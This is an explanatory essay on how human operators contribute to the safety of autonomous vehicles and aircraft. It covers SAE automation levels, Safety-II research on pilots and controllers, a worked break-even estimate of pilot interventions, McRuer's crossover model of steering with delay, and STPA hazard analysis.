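# How people contribute to the safety of autonomous systems: models of the operator and design for safe human action

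## What do people do for the safety of an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine that perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts for some period without moment-to-moment human control. Examples include driverless taxis, aircraft on autopilot, crewless ships and some medical devices, though they vary considerably in how long they can run without help. The Docklands Light Railway in London is an early example with a good safety record, but, as *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) points out, physical barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls its traffic. Cars on public roads and robots that share a factory floor with workers have no such protection. A person driving from York to London works out the details of the journey on the way. For a machine, designers have to supply those details or leave the machine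 to work them out without the understanding of the world that people acquire as they grow up.

People therefore remain part of most of these systems. An operator is anyone whose actions affect what the system does during use, such as a driver, a pilot, a supervisor of several machines, or an assistant in a distant control room. Accident reports tend to show operators at their worst because investigations start with something that went wrong. Operators' ordinary contribution to safety is harder to see, and describing it requires a few terms from engineering and psychology.

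### The control loop

In a control loop, a controller gives commands to a physical process, observes the result and gives further commands. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes the simple example of train doors in detail. The door controller can order the doors to open, close or stop part-way, and an actuator carries out the order. Sensors report the position of the door and whether anyone is standing in it. Other inputs indicate whether the train is moving, whether it is level with the platform and whether there is an emergency. From these inputs the controller builds a process model, which is its representation of the state of the doors and the train. This model can be wrong. For example, if the sensors miss a passenger standing in the doorway, the controller may order the doors to close, which is a reasonable order given its process model.

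A person can also be the controller in the same loop. Thomas (2020), an engineer who works on hazard analysis, describes an airliner crash in which the pilot raised the nose at low airspeed in the final seconds. The pilot believed that the autothrottle, which sets engine power, would "wake up" and add thrust, and the cockpit gave too little feedback to correct this belief. Thomas stresses that many other factors contributed to the accident.

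Thomas (2013) defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to an accident when combined with the worst conditions in the environment. A train moving with its doors open is in a hazardous state even if every passenger is sitting down. Distinguishing hazards from harm matters for the study of operators because people do much of their useful work by preventing hazards, or by acting after a hazard arises but before anyone is harmed.

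People need situation awareness to do that work. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley formally defined the term in 1995. As IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises it, a person perceives the relevant things nearby, understands what they mean, and projects what they are likely to do next. For example, a driver sees brake lights in the distance, realises that a queue is forming, and expects the lorry in front to slow sharply. A driver who sees the lights but draws no conclusion from them has only the first of these three parts.

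The last basic term is the safety case, which McDermid and colleagues describe as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. The environment matters because the same humanoid robot would face different hazards in a factory and in a retirement home. A safety case includes claims about what operators will do. If the argument for a test vehicle relies on a person braking in time, it needs evidence that people in that seat do so.

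### Who watches and who takes over

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International, provides the common vocabulary for automated driving. It sorts driving features into six levels. The easiest way to follow the levels is to ask who must watch the road and who is the fallback, who must respond when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

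- **Levels 0 to 2:** the driver watches the road and is the fallback. The car gives no sustained help at Level 0, handles either steering or speed at Level 1, and handles both at Level 2.
- **Level 3:** the system drives and watches the road, but a person must be ready to take over on request.
- **Level 4:** the system drives, watches the road and acts as its own fallback, within stated conditions such as a particular city centre.
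- **Level 5:** the system does the same wherever a human driver could manage.

A Level 3 driver does not have to monitor anything but must remain what SAE International calls "receptive". Its standard compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can notice without listening for it.

The levels record what designers expect of each party, but they are not evidence that people can or will meet those expectations. Under the standard, a driver who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf mention truck drivers whose attention lapsed because they used Level 2 features as though they were Level 3.

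Outside the private car, operators have quite different views of the situation, different powers and different deadlines.

| Role | What the person sees | What the person decides | What the person can do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with autopilot | Instruments, displays of the automation's mode, the view outside; hears radio traffic | Which modes to use, and whether the aircraft is doing what the flight needs | Change settings, disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand, negotiate another route | Seconds near the ground, often minutes in cruise |
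| Driver of a partly automated car (Level 2) | The road, the mirrors and the dashboard | When to switch the feature on or off, and whether its steering and speed are right | Steer, brake, switch the feature off | Immediately |
| Safety driver in a test vehicle | The road and the behaviour of a system still under development | Whether an odd manoeuvre is a fault that needs intervention | Take control, and report the fault to the engineers | Immediately, often with no further protection behind |
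| Remote assistant | Images from the vehicle's cameras and the problem that it reports | How the vehicle should proceed | Send advice or a new path; the vehicle keeps control of its motion | SAE sets no figure; the vehicle may have stopped to wait |
| Clinician using an automated device | The patient, the device's readings and its recommendations | Whether the output suits this patient | Override or stop the device, change the treatment, call for help | From seconds to hours, depending on the patient |

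The last column is the least exact. According to SAE International, a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it prompts the person to take over. Bloomfield and colleagues cite research from 2015 in which 8 to 10 seconds was enough for a driver to take over comfortably. At 110 km/h, a car covers roughly 250 to 300 metres in that time.

The remote assistant's job is easier in this respect. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The assistant identifies the object, and the vehicle does the driving. A remote driver's job is much harder because they must steer, accelerate and brake over a data link, reacting as quickly as a driver in the vehicle would, despite any delay the link adds.

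Safety drivers are the last layer of defence against a test vehicle's errors, and their reports help engineers correct those errors. Their job gets harder as the test programme succeeds. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that the faults drivers can easily detect disappear first, so the remaining ones tend to be harder for a person to notice and handle. Care and attention may not be enough for clinicians either. The same guidance cites a health informatics case study in which operators remained prone to automation-induced errors even when they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they did not trust the technology.

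### Safety-producing behaviour

A safety-producing behaviour is an action that keeps or restores a safety margin, such as distance, fuel, time or spare attention. Whether an action counts depends on what was sensible at the time, not on how things turned out. A pilot who slows down early behind a slower aircraft keeps a margin of distance. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), describes a less obvious example, in which crews who have struck a bird report it on the shared radio frequency. Reporting takes some effort and does not directly help their own aircraft, but it warns the crew behind.

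Following the rules is often sensible, but not always. United States aviation regulations allow the pilot in command to deviate from the operating rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires. A good outcome also does not prove that a crew behaved well. A crew can take a needless risk and still arrive safely, because airline flying offers many opportunities to notice and correct mistakes. Another crew can act appropriately and still have an accident. Holbrook and colleagues warn that analysts often label an action as positive or negative only after they know how the event ended.

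A record without errors is also not evidence of safety-producing behaviour. People may have anticipated problems skilfully, been lucky, or had an uneventful day. They take many protective actions before a threat appears, so an observer who waits for threats and errors will miss those actions.

The rejected take-off is a hard test of the definition. If a warning appears while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the crew can brake to a stop or take off and deal with the problem in the air. Before departure they calculate a decision speed, below which the aircraft should be able to stop on the remaining runway. Above that speed it may run off the end if the crew brake, but it can normally climb away with one engine out. Some classifications of "positive" pilot behaviour nevertheless list the rejected take-off as its own entry. Holbrook and colleagues object that rejecting a take-off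 is not universally safer than continuing, because the safer choice depends on the context in which the crew decide.

Suppose a crew brake for a minor warning well above the decision speed and stop a few metres short of the grass. No one is hurt, so a classification by outcome would record a success, though the decision was poor. Now suppose a crew lose an engine at that same speed, continue, and crash because of a further failure they could not have foreseen. Their decision was still sound. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to know what each crew knew. A flight recorder captures the speed and the braking but seldom the crew's reasons, so Holbrook and colleagues want researchers to combine recorded data with crews' own reports. The drawback of the definition is that two experts may disagree about whether a decision was sensible, whereas they would easily agree on whether the aircraft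 crashed.

### Safety-I and Safety-II

Aviation and medicine have detailed classifications of error but very few of success. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, attributes this imbalance to the usual definition of safety, which is that a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) calls this view Safety-I. Managers who hold it look for the causes of each failure, then remove them or put up barriers. They tend to regard people as a liability because people vary more than any other component.

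Safety-II means ensuring that as many things as possible go right under varying conditions. According to Hollnagel and colleagues, complex work usually succeeds because people keep adjusting their actions to the circumstances, including what others are doing or are about to do. The same adjustments occasionally combine into a failure. If so, a manager who tries to eliminate all variation may remove some errors along with the actions that were preventing others.

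Hollnagel and colleagues illustrate the point with an activity that fails once in 10,000 times. Under Safety-I, people study the one failure and leave the other 9,999 cases unexamined. This is a good reason to study ordinary work, but it does not measure the human contribution, since some of those 9,999 cases would have gone right whatever anyone did. Proponents of studying ordinary work want to keep the older methods and combine the two views. Holbrook (2021), in *How Safety Thinking Impacts Safety Learning*, likewise includes in human performance both actions that promote safety and actions that can reduce it. Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis that Thomas presents, disputes Hollnagel's account of what safety engineers traditionally do.

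Hollnagel and colleagues also distinguish work as imagined, which is the task as described in procedures, plans and designs, from work as done, which is what people actually do as conditions change. The Flight Safety Foundation, reporting Hollnagel's argument, associates designers and managers with work as imagined, and pilots and maintenance technicians with work as done. For example, an emergency doctor who read and applied all fifty or more pages of a headache guideline for every patient with a headache would have almost no time left to treat anyone.

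The gap between work as imagined and work as done can be wide even where procedures are precise. According to an analysis that Holbrook and colleagues cite, only 12.4% of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports fully complied with the published height and route of the arrival procedure. That figure does not show whether the other flights were more or less safe. Some may have been avoiding a storm, but the tracks alone do not show why they deviated. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, cautions that anyone who assumes that work as imagined is correct, and studies only departures from it, has already adopted the Safety-I view.

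Every design for an autonomous system includes some assumptions about what people will do, known as "work as imagined". For example, a designer may assume that the driver will supervise the feature. What people actually do is "work as done", as when the truck drivers treated Level 2 as Level 3. Automating more does not solve the problem because, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983, it leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate.

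Engineers who want to rely on people, and to justify doing so, therefore need to work out how to represent a person precisely enough to analyse without replacing the real operator with an imagined one. They also need to work out how to design the machine so that people can keep doing what they do well.

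## How much safety do people produce, and how can it be measured?

Analysts have linked human error to 70 to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents, and some companies treat that figure as a reason to remove the pilot. Holbrook and colleagues recount that Uber, in its 2016 plan for urban air taxis, named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible. To justify that conclusion, one would also need to know how many accidents pilots prevented, which accident statistics don't show. Holbrook (2021) warns in *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions* that rare failures are not a representative sample of human performance.

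### A thought experiment with 244 million flights

In *Learning from what goes well*, the NASA researcher Barshi (2023) works through a thought experiment that he credits to a 2018 presentation by Jon Holbrook. It combines three published figures. Boeing counted 388 accidents in 244 million jet departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016. Human error contributed to up to 80% of accidents. A 2013 report by a working group on flight-deck automation found that pilots step in to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. Multiplying these figures sorts the flights into four groups.

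| | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome attributed to human intervention | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Outcome not attributed to human intervention | 195,199,690 | 78 |

Barshi argues that anyone who studies only errors and failures looks at the 310 accidents and ignores the 48.8 million flights on which a crew dealt with a malfunction. This is hard to dispute as an argument about where to look for data. It is weaker as an argument that pilots make flying safer, because not all of those 48.8 million flights were averted accidents. Many of the malfunctions would have harmed nobody even if the crew had done nothing.

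The table can still answer a narrower question, which is how often an intervention would have to avert an accident for pilots to come out ahead. Let *p* be the share of interventions that do so. Pilots prevent more accidents than they cause if

48,799,922 × *p* > 310

which means that *p* must exceed about 0.0000064, or one intervention in 157,000. If the true share were one in 10,000, crews would have averted about 4,880 accidents over the decade, nearly sixteen for each one they helped to cause. If it were one in a million, they would have averted 49 and the case for removing them would look strong. None of the three published figures gives *p*. The threshold is low enough that pilots probably clear it, since some malfunctions, such as an engine failure just after take-off, would quickly end in a crash if nobody responded. But that is a judgement about aircraft, and the table does not support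 it.

The break-even also depends on several assumptions. It counts every accident involving human error as one that people caused and that would not have happened without them, which is probably too harsh on pilots. Lowering the share of these accidents from 80% to 70% makes little difference, giving 272 accidents and a break-even of one in 180,000. The 20% figure matters more, because the calculation applies it to every airline in the world for ten years and assumes one intervention per affected flight. People also quote it loosely. *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management, Resilience, and Learning* (Samu and Kiernan, 2025) uses it for "malfunctions or off-nominal situations", a broader category than the malfunctions in Barshi's version. Finally, the calculation weighs all accidents equally, whether they kill hundreds of people or no one.

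The assumption that matters most for autonomy is about what replaces the pilot. The simple break-even compares a pilot with an empty seat, and no one proposes an empty seat. A replacement system would avert some of the accidents that pilots now avert, and it would cause some of its own. Let *r* be the share of those averted accidents that the replacement would also avert, and *a* the number of new accidents it would introduce. Even if removing pilots eliminated all 310 accidents, flying would become safer only if

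310 > 48,799,922 × *p* × (1 − *r*) + *a*

When *r* and *a* are both zero, this is the earlier break-even. If the replacement could handle 90% of the dangerous cases and never caused an accident itself, pilots would be safer than the replacement only if more than one intervention in about 15,700 averted an accident. At 99%, the figure is one in about 1,570. A replacement that caused 310 accidents of its own could not improve safety, whatever the value of *p*. An advocate of full autonomy therefore has to estimate both *r* and *a*, and estimating *r* requires knowing what pilots do in the dangerous cases.

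Barshi also criticises his own starting figures. He argues that all accidents result from human limitations, that all successful operations result from human capabilities, and that pilots intervene in some way on every flight. With those corrections, the break-even becomes one flight in about 629,000. The corrections may well describe aviation better, but they leave the bottom row of the table empty, because if people contribute to every flight, there are no flights without them to use for comparison. "People" must then include designers and mechanics as well as crews.

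Researchers who want to know what people contribute to safety have to study flights on which nothing went wrong, because accidents are too rare to help much. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, at a rate of one fatal accident in ten million operations, the effect of a single safety measure can take up to six years to appear in the statistics, and many other things change in that time.

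### What pilots and controllers report

Holbrook and colleagues began by interviewing 21 pilots from a major airline at an American airport, during breaks between flights. Each pilot described a specific unplanned or unexpected event from routine flying. This kept the conversation on what the pilot had actually done, whereas earlier researchers had given groups of operators a made-up disturbance and asked how they would deal with it. The interviewers then asked follow-up questions based on four abilities that Hollnagel considers necessary for resilient performance: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. Resilient performance means keeping an operation going by adjusting before, during or after a disturbance.

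The team coded the transcripts line by line and combined the results with interviews of 12 air traffic controllers who had worked in airport towers.

| Ability | Strategies that operators described | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Predict where a procedure will not fit, what a colleague may not know, or which resource will run short; prepare another plan and decide what would trigger it | Comparing the time a task needs with the time available |
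| Monitor | Watch for signs that conditions have changed or that the plan will stop working; check one's own workload and limits | Noticing stress or inexperience in a crew's voice |
| Respond | Change the plan to reduce risk or help others, negotiate, share out work, ask for help, drop or delay tasks, or wait for information | Keeping to the plan because acting without a critical fact could make things worse |
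| Learn | Compare the situation with past experience, know the formal rules, teach others | Running through a procedure mentally before relying on it |

This work is difficult to see. For example, a crew deliberately waiting for information looks the same from outside as a crew that has not noticed the problem. Other strategies involve several parties with different aims, as when pilots wanted a smooth approach but controllers asked for a steeper one to keep traffic moving. The pilots described safety as the foundation of their goals, with helping others, efficiency and comfort built on it, and they negotiated according to how risky a concession seemed.

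The interviews do not show how often any of this happens, because the team did not ask pilots for rates. The team did ask the controllers, in a written questionnaire, and all 12 said that they performed resiliently at work. Ten said they did so at least once per session, which is one of several spells at a working position during an eight-hour shift. Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that the written rules did not specify, and seven of those nine did so at least daily. Nine also classed more than half of these decisions as resilient, and seven classed more than 90% that way.

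These percentages call for caution because there were only 12 controllers, they averaged 33 years of experience, and the researchers had opened each day with a presentation on resilience and its four abilities. People who have just heard a flattering description of expert work are likely to recognise themselves in it. The answers about particular behaviours are more useful because they vary. Eleven of the 12 said they added safety buffers, such as extra spacing, at least once per session, and eight said they improvised on standard procedures that often. Only three said they invented workarounds at that rate. If the answers are roughly right, controllers adapt often, but mostly by adding buffers and adjusting existing procedures.

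### What the flight recorders add

Memory is unreliable, so Holbrook and colleagues looked for two of the strategies in recorded flight data. Many airlines routinely collect such data and flag flights that exceed set limits.

The team first studied anticipation. Airlines flag an aircraft that is still flying too fast at 1,000 feet during its descent, because it may be on an unstable approach. The team trained a neural network to distinguish 500 flagged flights from 500 unflagged ones, using 60 of the 300 variables recorded on each flight. At each point in the descent, the network estimated the probability that the aircraft would be too fast at 1,000 feet. The team then searched the unflagged flights for cases in which this probability rose and then fell, since the fall might mean that the crew had corrected the problem early.

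Holbrook and colleagues illustrate the method with two flights. On the first, the crew had selected a higher speed than usual for that stage. When they reset it, the nose rose slightly, the aircraft slowed and the score dropped sharply. On the second, the aircraft was descending unusually fast and gaining speed until the pilot reduced the rate of descent. The speed stayed above the usual range for a while, but the aircraft did not trigger the flag at 1,000 feet. Neither flight would have attracted attention in an ordinary safety review.

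This is about as close as the study comes to measuring *p*, and it is still far from it. The score estimates the chance of excess speed at 1,000 feet, but most aircraft that are too fast at that height do not crash. To count an early correction as a fraction of an averted accident, an analyst would also need the probability that excess speed leads to an accident. The method also cannot give the fleet's rate of corrections, because the researchers chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged flights. The recorder shows that the crew reset the speed, but not whether they foresaw trouble or were just carrying out the next step of the descent.

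The second analysis concerned how crews manage priorities. Before take-off, pilots must move the rudder, ailerons and elevators through their full range to check that they work, but they can choose when to do it. Across 980 departures from Barcelona, no crew did the check before starting to taxi. Almost half (478) did it at one right-angle turn onto the taxiway beside the runway, and five such turns accounted for about two-thirds of the checks. At the most popular turn, pilots can probably see the runway and the queue, and only one plausible route remains, so they have attention to spare. Holbrook and colleagues infer that crews timed the check strategically. That is plausible, though a shared habit or an airline's training could produce the same cluster. The analysis also doesn't show that crews who did the check elsewhere were less safe.

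The finding that only 12.4% of arrivals fully met the published procedure is also hard to interpret. An aircraft counted as compliant if it passed within 300 feet of each required height and within a mile of the route's centreline. Those margins are fairly generous, and the analysis left out the procedure's speed limits. The low figure could reflect sensible adaptation, unrealistic procedures or imprecise flying, and each explanation calls for a different remedy.

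### Putting the records together

Operators can explain their goals and what they knew, but they reconstruct events from memory and tend not to report routine successes. Air traffic controllers told Holbrook and colleagues that adapting to disturbances was "what they get paid to do", and that they would probably file a positive report only for something extraordinary, such as talking a novice pilot down through cloud. Reporting forms also offer few ways to record what operators did. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential accounts of incidents, had 17 categories for the primary problem but only four for the controller's response. The controllers suggested 16 more response categories, including checking a pilot's intentions and offering alternatives.

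Trained observers can record what people do without relying on those people to remember it, but the established observation programmes start from threats and errors and so miss early precautions. The air navigation services of the United Kingdom and Ireland have used a survey that includes precautions by controllers, such as defensive controlling and active listening, but it covers only five kinds of behaviour. Observers also have to infer intentions, and they can sit in on only a small share of shifts and flights.

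System records cover far more flights than crews' accounts do and give exact times and speeds, but researchers need the accounts to learn why crews acted as they did. Privacy rules often prevent researchers from matching the two. The main American programme for sharing safety data removes the time of each flight and the airline's name from much of its data before analysts see it. This protects crews and companies from punishment but makes it impossible to link the records reliably.

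Later researchers have tried to extract more from existing data. In 2023, Matthews, Barshi and Feldman, in *An Approach to Identifying Aspects of Positive Pilot Behavior*, applied language processing to 239,657 reports from NASA's reporting system, covering 1988 to 2022. They reasoned that reports of incidents that did not become accidents often include what someone did to prevent one. A language model classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, and they discarded the negative ones. They then reduced the remaining 368,206 sentences to a basic form such as "someone did something" and grouped those with similar meanings. This produced 3,274 clusters, although about half the sentences fitted none of them.

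An expert reviewed a selection of the clusters, and the team sorted them into five kinds of action: dealing with failed automation, managing the aircraft's state, assessing its condition, diagnosing failed sensors and systems, and coping with complicated procedures or airspace. Some of the results fit poorly. For instance, the sentence chosen to represent "taking control with failed flight director" is about a crew calling for taxi while the writer was busy with a checklist. The tone filter is also a questionable guide to helpful behaviour. Its underlying model was trained on about 60 million Twitter posts labelled by their emojis, and 92% of the sentences it kept were neutral. The filter could discard a sentence such as "the autopilot failed badly and I took over", even if taking over was exactly the right action.

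Even so, the categories help show what could replace a pilot. In three of the five, Matthews and colleagues see pilots making up for failures or limits of existing systems. They suggest that manufacturers could reduce the need for this by making those systems far more reliable, with a failure rate of about one in a billion. The other two, assessing the aircraft and coping with complicated procedures, involve observation and judgement that no equipment on board can currently reproduce. This suggests that *r* in the break-even differs greatly between kinds of intervention, so a single average could mislead.

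A more promising way to measure the value of an action is to compare crews who faced the same conditions and acted differently. Baron and Peterson proposed this in *Flight Safety Data Storytelling* (2025). In their example, a heavy Airbus begins its final descent at 190 knots with a tailwind. The wind makes the aircraft descend faster than usual, and it starts to accelerate. One crew follow the trained sequence and extend the flaps to the second setting. The speed then exceeds the limit for that setting, the airline flags the flight and engineers have to inspect the aircraft. Another crew lower the landing gear first. The extra drag slows the aircraft until they can extend the flaps safely, and the airline never learns what they did.

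In the proposed system, an algorithm would start from the flagged flight, find others that began in similar conditions but had no problem, and identify what those crews did differently. It would then show the results to pilots approaching the same situation. The comparison could measure how much lowering the gear early reduces the chance of exceeding the limit, which the earlier flight-data analyses could not do. But the flights would have to match in every respect that matters, including some that no instrument records, such as how tired the crew were. The system is an early concept that Baron and Peterson have not yet tested on real flights.

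Samu and Kiernan want to combine such methods with live risk monitoring and resilience training, under the heading of learning from all operations. Their position paper synthesises earlier work and adds no new data. They sensibly warn that machine-learning tools for aviation still have problems with false alarms, transparency and validation that must be solved before anyone can trust them in safety-critical roles. Six years after the NASA study, researchers had better ideas for measuring what crews contribute but had still not measured how many accidents crews prevent.

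### Is success worth studying?

Nancy Leveson doubts that this is the right line of research. In *Safety III* (2020), she calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", particularly if it draws resources away from methods that work. Drawing on 40 years in safety engineering, she writes that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a straw man, because engineers have long tried to prevent accidents rather than waiting to investigate them. Cooper's *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020), published in *Safety Science*, also criticises Safety-II, along with several related movements.

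Part of Leveson's objection is that "things that go right" could mean almost anything. In an example from *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), a chemical plant meets its daily production quota, which is something going right, while releasing toxic chemicals. Successes and failures like these can increase together, so counting successes does not measure safety unless someone first specifies which losses matter and which hazards lead to them.

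She also argues that people learn very little from success and can learn the wrong lesson. Following the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, she holds that people under pressure to be efficient drift towards the edge of safe behaviour, and usually discover that edge only by crossing it. Someone who skips a step in a procedure without consequence comes to believe that skipping it is safe. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, treated patients hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with changes in how operators used it, led to a massive overdose. A researcher studying its successful treatments might have seen skilled, fast operators and recommended that others copy them.

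This is a serious problem for any research that treats a good outcome as proof of good behaviour. It is less serious for Holbrook and colleagues, who insist on judging behaviour separately from outcomes and regard Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary. Their defenders can also answer the point about definitions by using Leveson's terms to give "going right" a definite meaning. A researcher could count how often an aircraft enters a specified hazardous state and how often the crew bring it out again, and record what they did.

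The flight-data studies nevertheless support Leveson on one point. Records of success seem to be informative mainly when an analyst can compare them with records of failure. Holbrook and colleagues could recognise an early correction only because they had used 500 flagged flights to train their network to recognise trouble. Baron and Peterson's method also starts from a flight that went wrong. The Barcelona analysis had no failures for comparison, and it reveals the least about safety.

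Leveson and resilience engineers also disagree about how much designers should count on people to adapt. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020), a blog post written during one of Leveson's workshops, presents their views as opposites. In that account, Leveson thinks that if a system depends on human adaptation, its engineers have not controlled its hazards properly, while resilience engineers think such dependence is inevitable because complex systems are messy. Leveson takes a less absolute view in her later paper. She accepts that engineers keep people in systems because people provide flexibility and can deal with unexpected events, but she says the design must allow them to do this, for example by giving them accurate information in time to act. On that point the two sides are not very far apart, and engineers should design for a crew's ability to adapt and test it.

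### What this means for autonomous vehicles

All of the measurements above come from pilots and air traffic controllers. They do not show whether comparable data exist for safety drivers, remote assistants or the owners of partly automated cars. The aviation numbers are not a reliable guide to those roles, because an airline pilot has years of training, a colleague in the next seat and, for much of the flight, time to think. The break-even of one in 157,000 also reflects how rarely airliners crash. The same calculation for a fleet of test cars would need that fleet's own figures for takeovers, collisions to which operators contributed, and takeovers that prevented a collision.

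The last of these would again be the hardest to obtain. A safety driver who brakes early may have prevented a crash or interrupted a car that was about to brake by itself, and a cautious driver will make many of these unnecessary takeovers. Engineers could rerun the recorded scene in a simulator without the driver's action to see what the vehicle's software would have done, an option the airline studies lacked. The result would depend on how well the simulator predicts the reactions of everyone else on the road, and it would cover only the moments when the driver took over. It would miss a driver who sees a football roll between parked cars and gets ready to brake for a child who never appears, because the log would contain no takeover to replay.

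## How is a person modelled as a controller?

To predict what a driver will do in a car that hasn't been built yet, engineers model the driver as the controller in a control loop, who acts on the difference between what they see and what they want. Control engineers use an equation to describe continuous steering. Safety analysts draw a diagram of the driver's beliefs and decisions, which is less exact but can also describe a driver who fails to act when they should.

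### Steering with a delay

Researchers have treated operators as engineering components since the 1940s. *Fractional Order Modeling of Human Operator Behavior* (2016) recounts a theory from 1948 in which the operator makes separate, rapid corrections that only seem continuous. In 1959 the engineer Duane McRuer divided an operator's behaviour into a part that a fairly simple equation can reproduce and a remainder, called the "remnant".

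McRuer's crossover model gives an equation for the predictable part. It describes the person and the machine together:

H(s) · P(s) ≈ w · e^(−sT) / s

Here H(s) is the person's response to the error they see, and P(s) is the machine's response to the person's commands. The variable s comes from the Laplace transform, which turns equations about change over time into algebraic ones. Dividing by s means accumulating over time, and multiplying by e^(−sT) means delaying by T seconds. According to *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020), the effective delay T includes transport delays and the fast lags of nerves and muscles. The crossover frequency w, in radians per second, measures how quickly the person corrects errors.

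The person moves the machine back towards its target at a speed of w times the error they saw T seconds ago. If w is 3 and a car is 10 centimetres left of its lane centre, the driver brings it back at 30 centimetres per second. When the car reaches the centre, the driver is still responding to where it was T seconds earlier, so the car overshoots slightly.

The equation describes the person and the machine together because people adapt to what they control. If a steady command makes the machine move at a steady speed, the person only has to respond in proportion to the error. If a steady command makes it accelerate, the person also has to respond to how fast the error is changing. The product of H and P is roughly the same in both cases, but only near the crossover frequency.

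Delay matters because a late correction can make an error worse. Suppose the car weaves from side to side in a regular wave of frequency f. Setting s = jf, where j is the square root of −1, gives the strength and timing of the response. Its strength is w/f, which equals 1 when f = w, and this is where the crossover frequency gets its name. Dividing by s makes the response lag by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians. A pure delay adds a further lag of frequency times delay, as *Adaptive Control* (2024) sets out, so the total lag at the crossover frequency is π/2 + wT. If that total reaches half a cycle, or π, each correction pushes the car the way it is already going and the weaving never dies out. The phase margin is the lag still available before that happens:

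π − (π/2 + wT) = π/2 − wT

For example, if a driver has w = 3 and T = 0.3 seconds, then wT is 0.9 and the margin is 1.571 − 0.9 = 0.671 radians, or about 38 degrees. Dividing the margin by w gives the further delay the loop can tolerate.

| Illustrative case | w (rad/s) | T (s) | Phase margin | Further delay tolerated | Time for a weave to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in the car | 3 | 0.3 | 38° | 0.22 s | 0.5 s |
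| Same driver over a link that adds 0.2 s | 3 | 0.5 | 4° | 0.02 s | 11 s |
| Remote driver who corrects more gently | 2 | 0.5 | 33° | 0.29 s | 1.1 s |

The last column is only a rough guide, because it comes from solving the equation as though it held at every frequency, which goes beyond what McRuer's model covers. By this estimate, a car with a margin of 4 degrees would weave about once every two seconds, and the weaving would barely fade.

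A remote driver can therefore cope with a link delay of 0.2 seconds, but only by steering more gently. To recover the whole 38 degrees, the driver would have to reduce w to 1.8. Gusts and bends would then push the car further off course before the driver brought it back, so the car would need a lower speed or a wider lane. A varying delay is worse than a steady one. If the link delay rose to 0.3 seconds before a driver at w = 3 had adapted, the margin would be negative and the weaving would grow. Remote assistants avoid this problem because they don't steer.

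These numbers apply to an attentive person who is tracking a target. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) notes that such models mainly represent control behaviour in certain tasks and are not meant to represent the operator's psychology. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) points out that the crossover model is also limited because it describes a pilot with fixed behaviour, flying an aircraft that always responds in the same way. The 2022 paper's own model adapts as the aircraft's control system changes, but the pilot's reaction delay makes this difficult because the modelled pilot has to predict the future state of a system that is still changing.

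The crossover model is even less useful for a safety driver who is watching a car steer itself. That driver isn't correcting anything, so w has no value until they take the wheel, and whether they do depends on what they think the car is doing.

### What the person believes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on the idea that accidents can happen when nothing has broken. The STPA handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft, therefore stayed shut. The pilots expected them to open as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. This accelerated the aircraft forwards, and it eventually hit a highway embankment.

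STPA analysts describe the pilots in this kind of accident with the same control loop and process model that they use for software such as the train-door controller. Poor feedback can lead skilled people to control a system badly. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator didn't reproduce the dip, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Replacing the pedals or retraining the pilots would not have addressed the cause.

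Thomas (2018), in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*, sets out four steps:

1. Analysts identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. According to ICAO's *SRM Methodology STPA*, guidance from the United Nations aviation agency, they also decide where the system ends and whether to include losses other than accidents, such as breaches of security.
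2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, they look for unsafe control actions. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give it too early, too late or out of order, or stop it too soon or hold it too long.
4. They work out how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a correct command could fail to take effect. They then write design requirements to prevent these scenarios.

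The fourth step of STPA is hardest when the controller is a person. In *Engineering for humans*, her 2017 MIT master's thesis, Megan France observes that STPA makes analysts consider how conditions lead to "errors" but offers little guidance on why people behave as they do. Her extension adds three questions: how the person chose the action; what they believed about the state of the process, its behaviour and the environment; and how they formed and updated those beliefs. The aim is to understand why an unsafe action could look appropriate to the person who took it.

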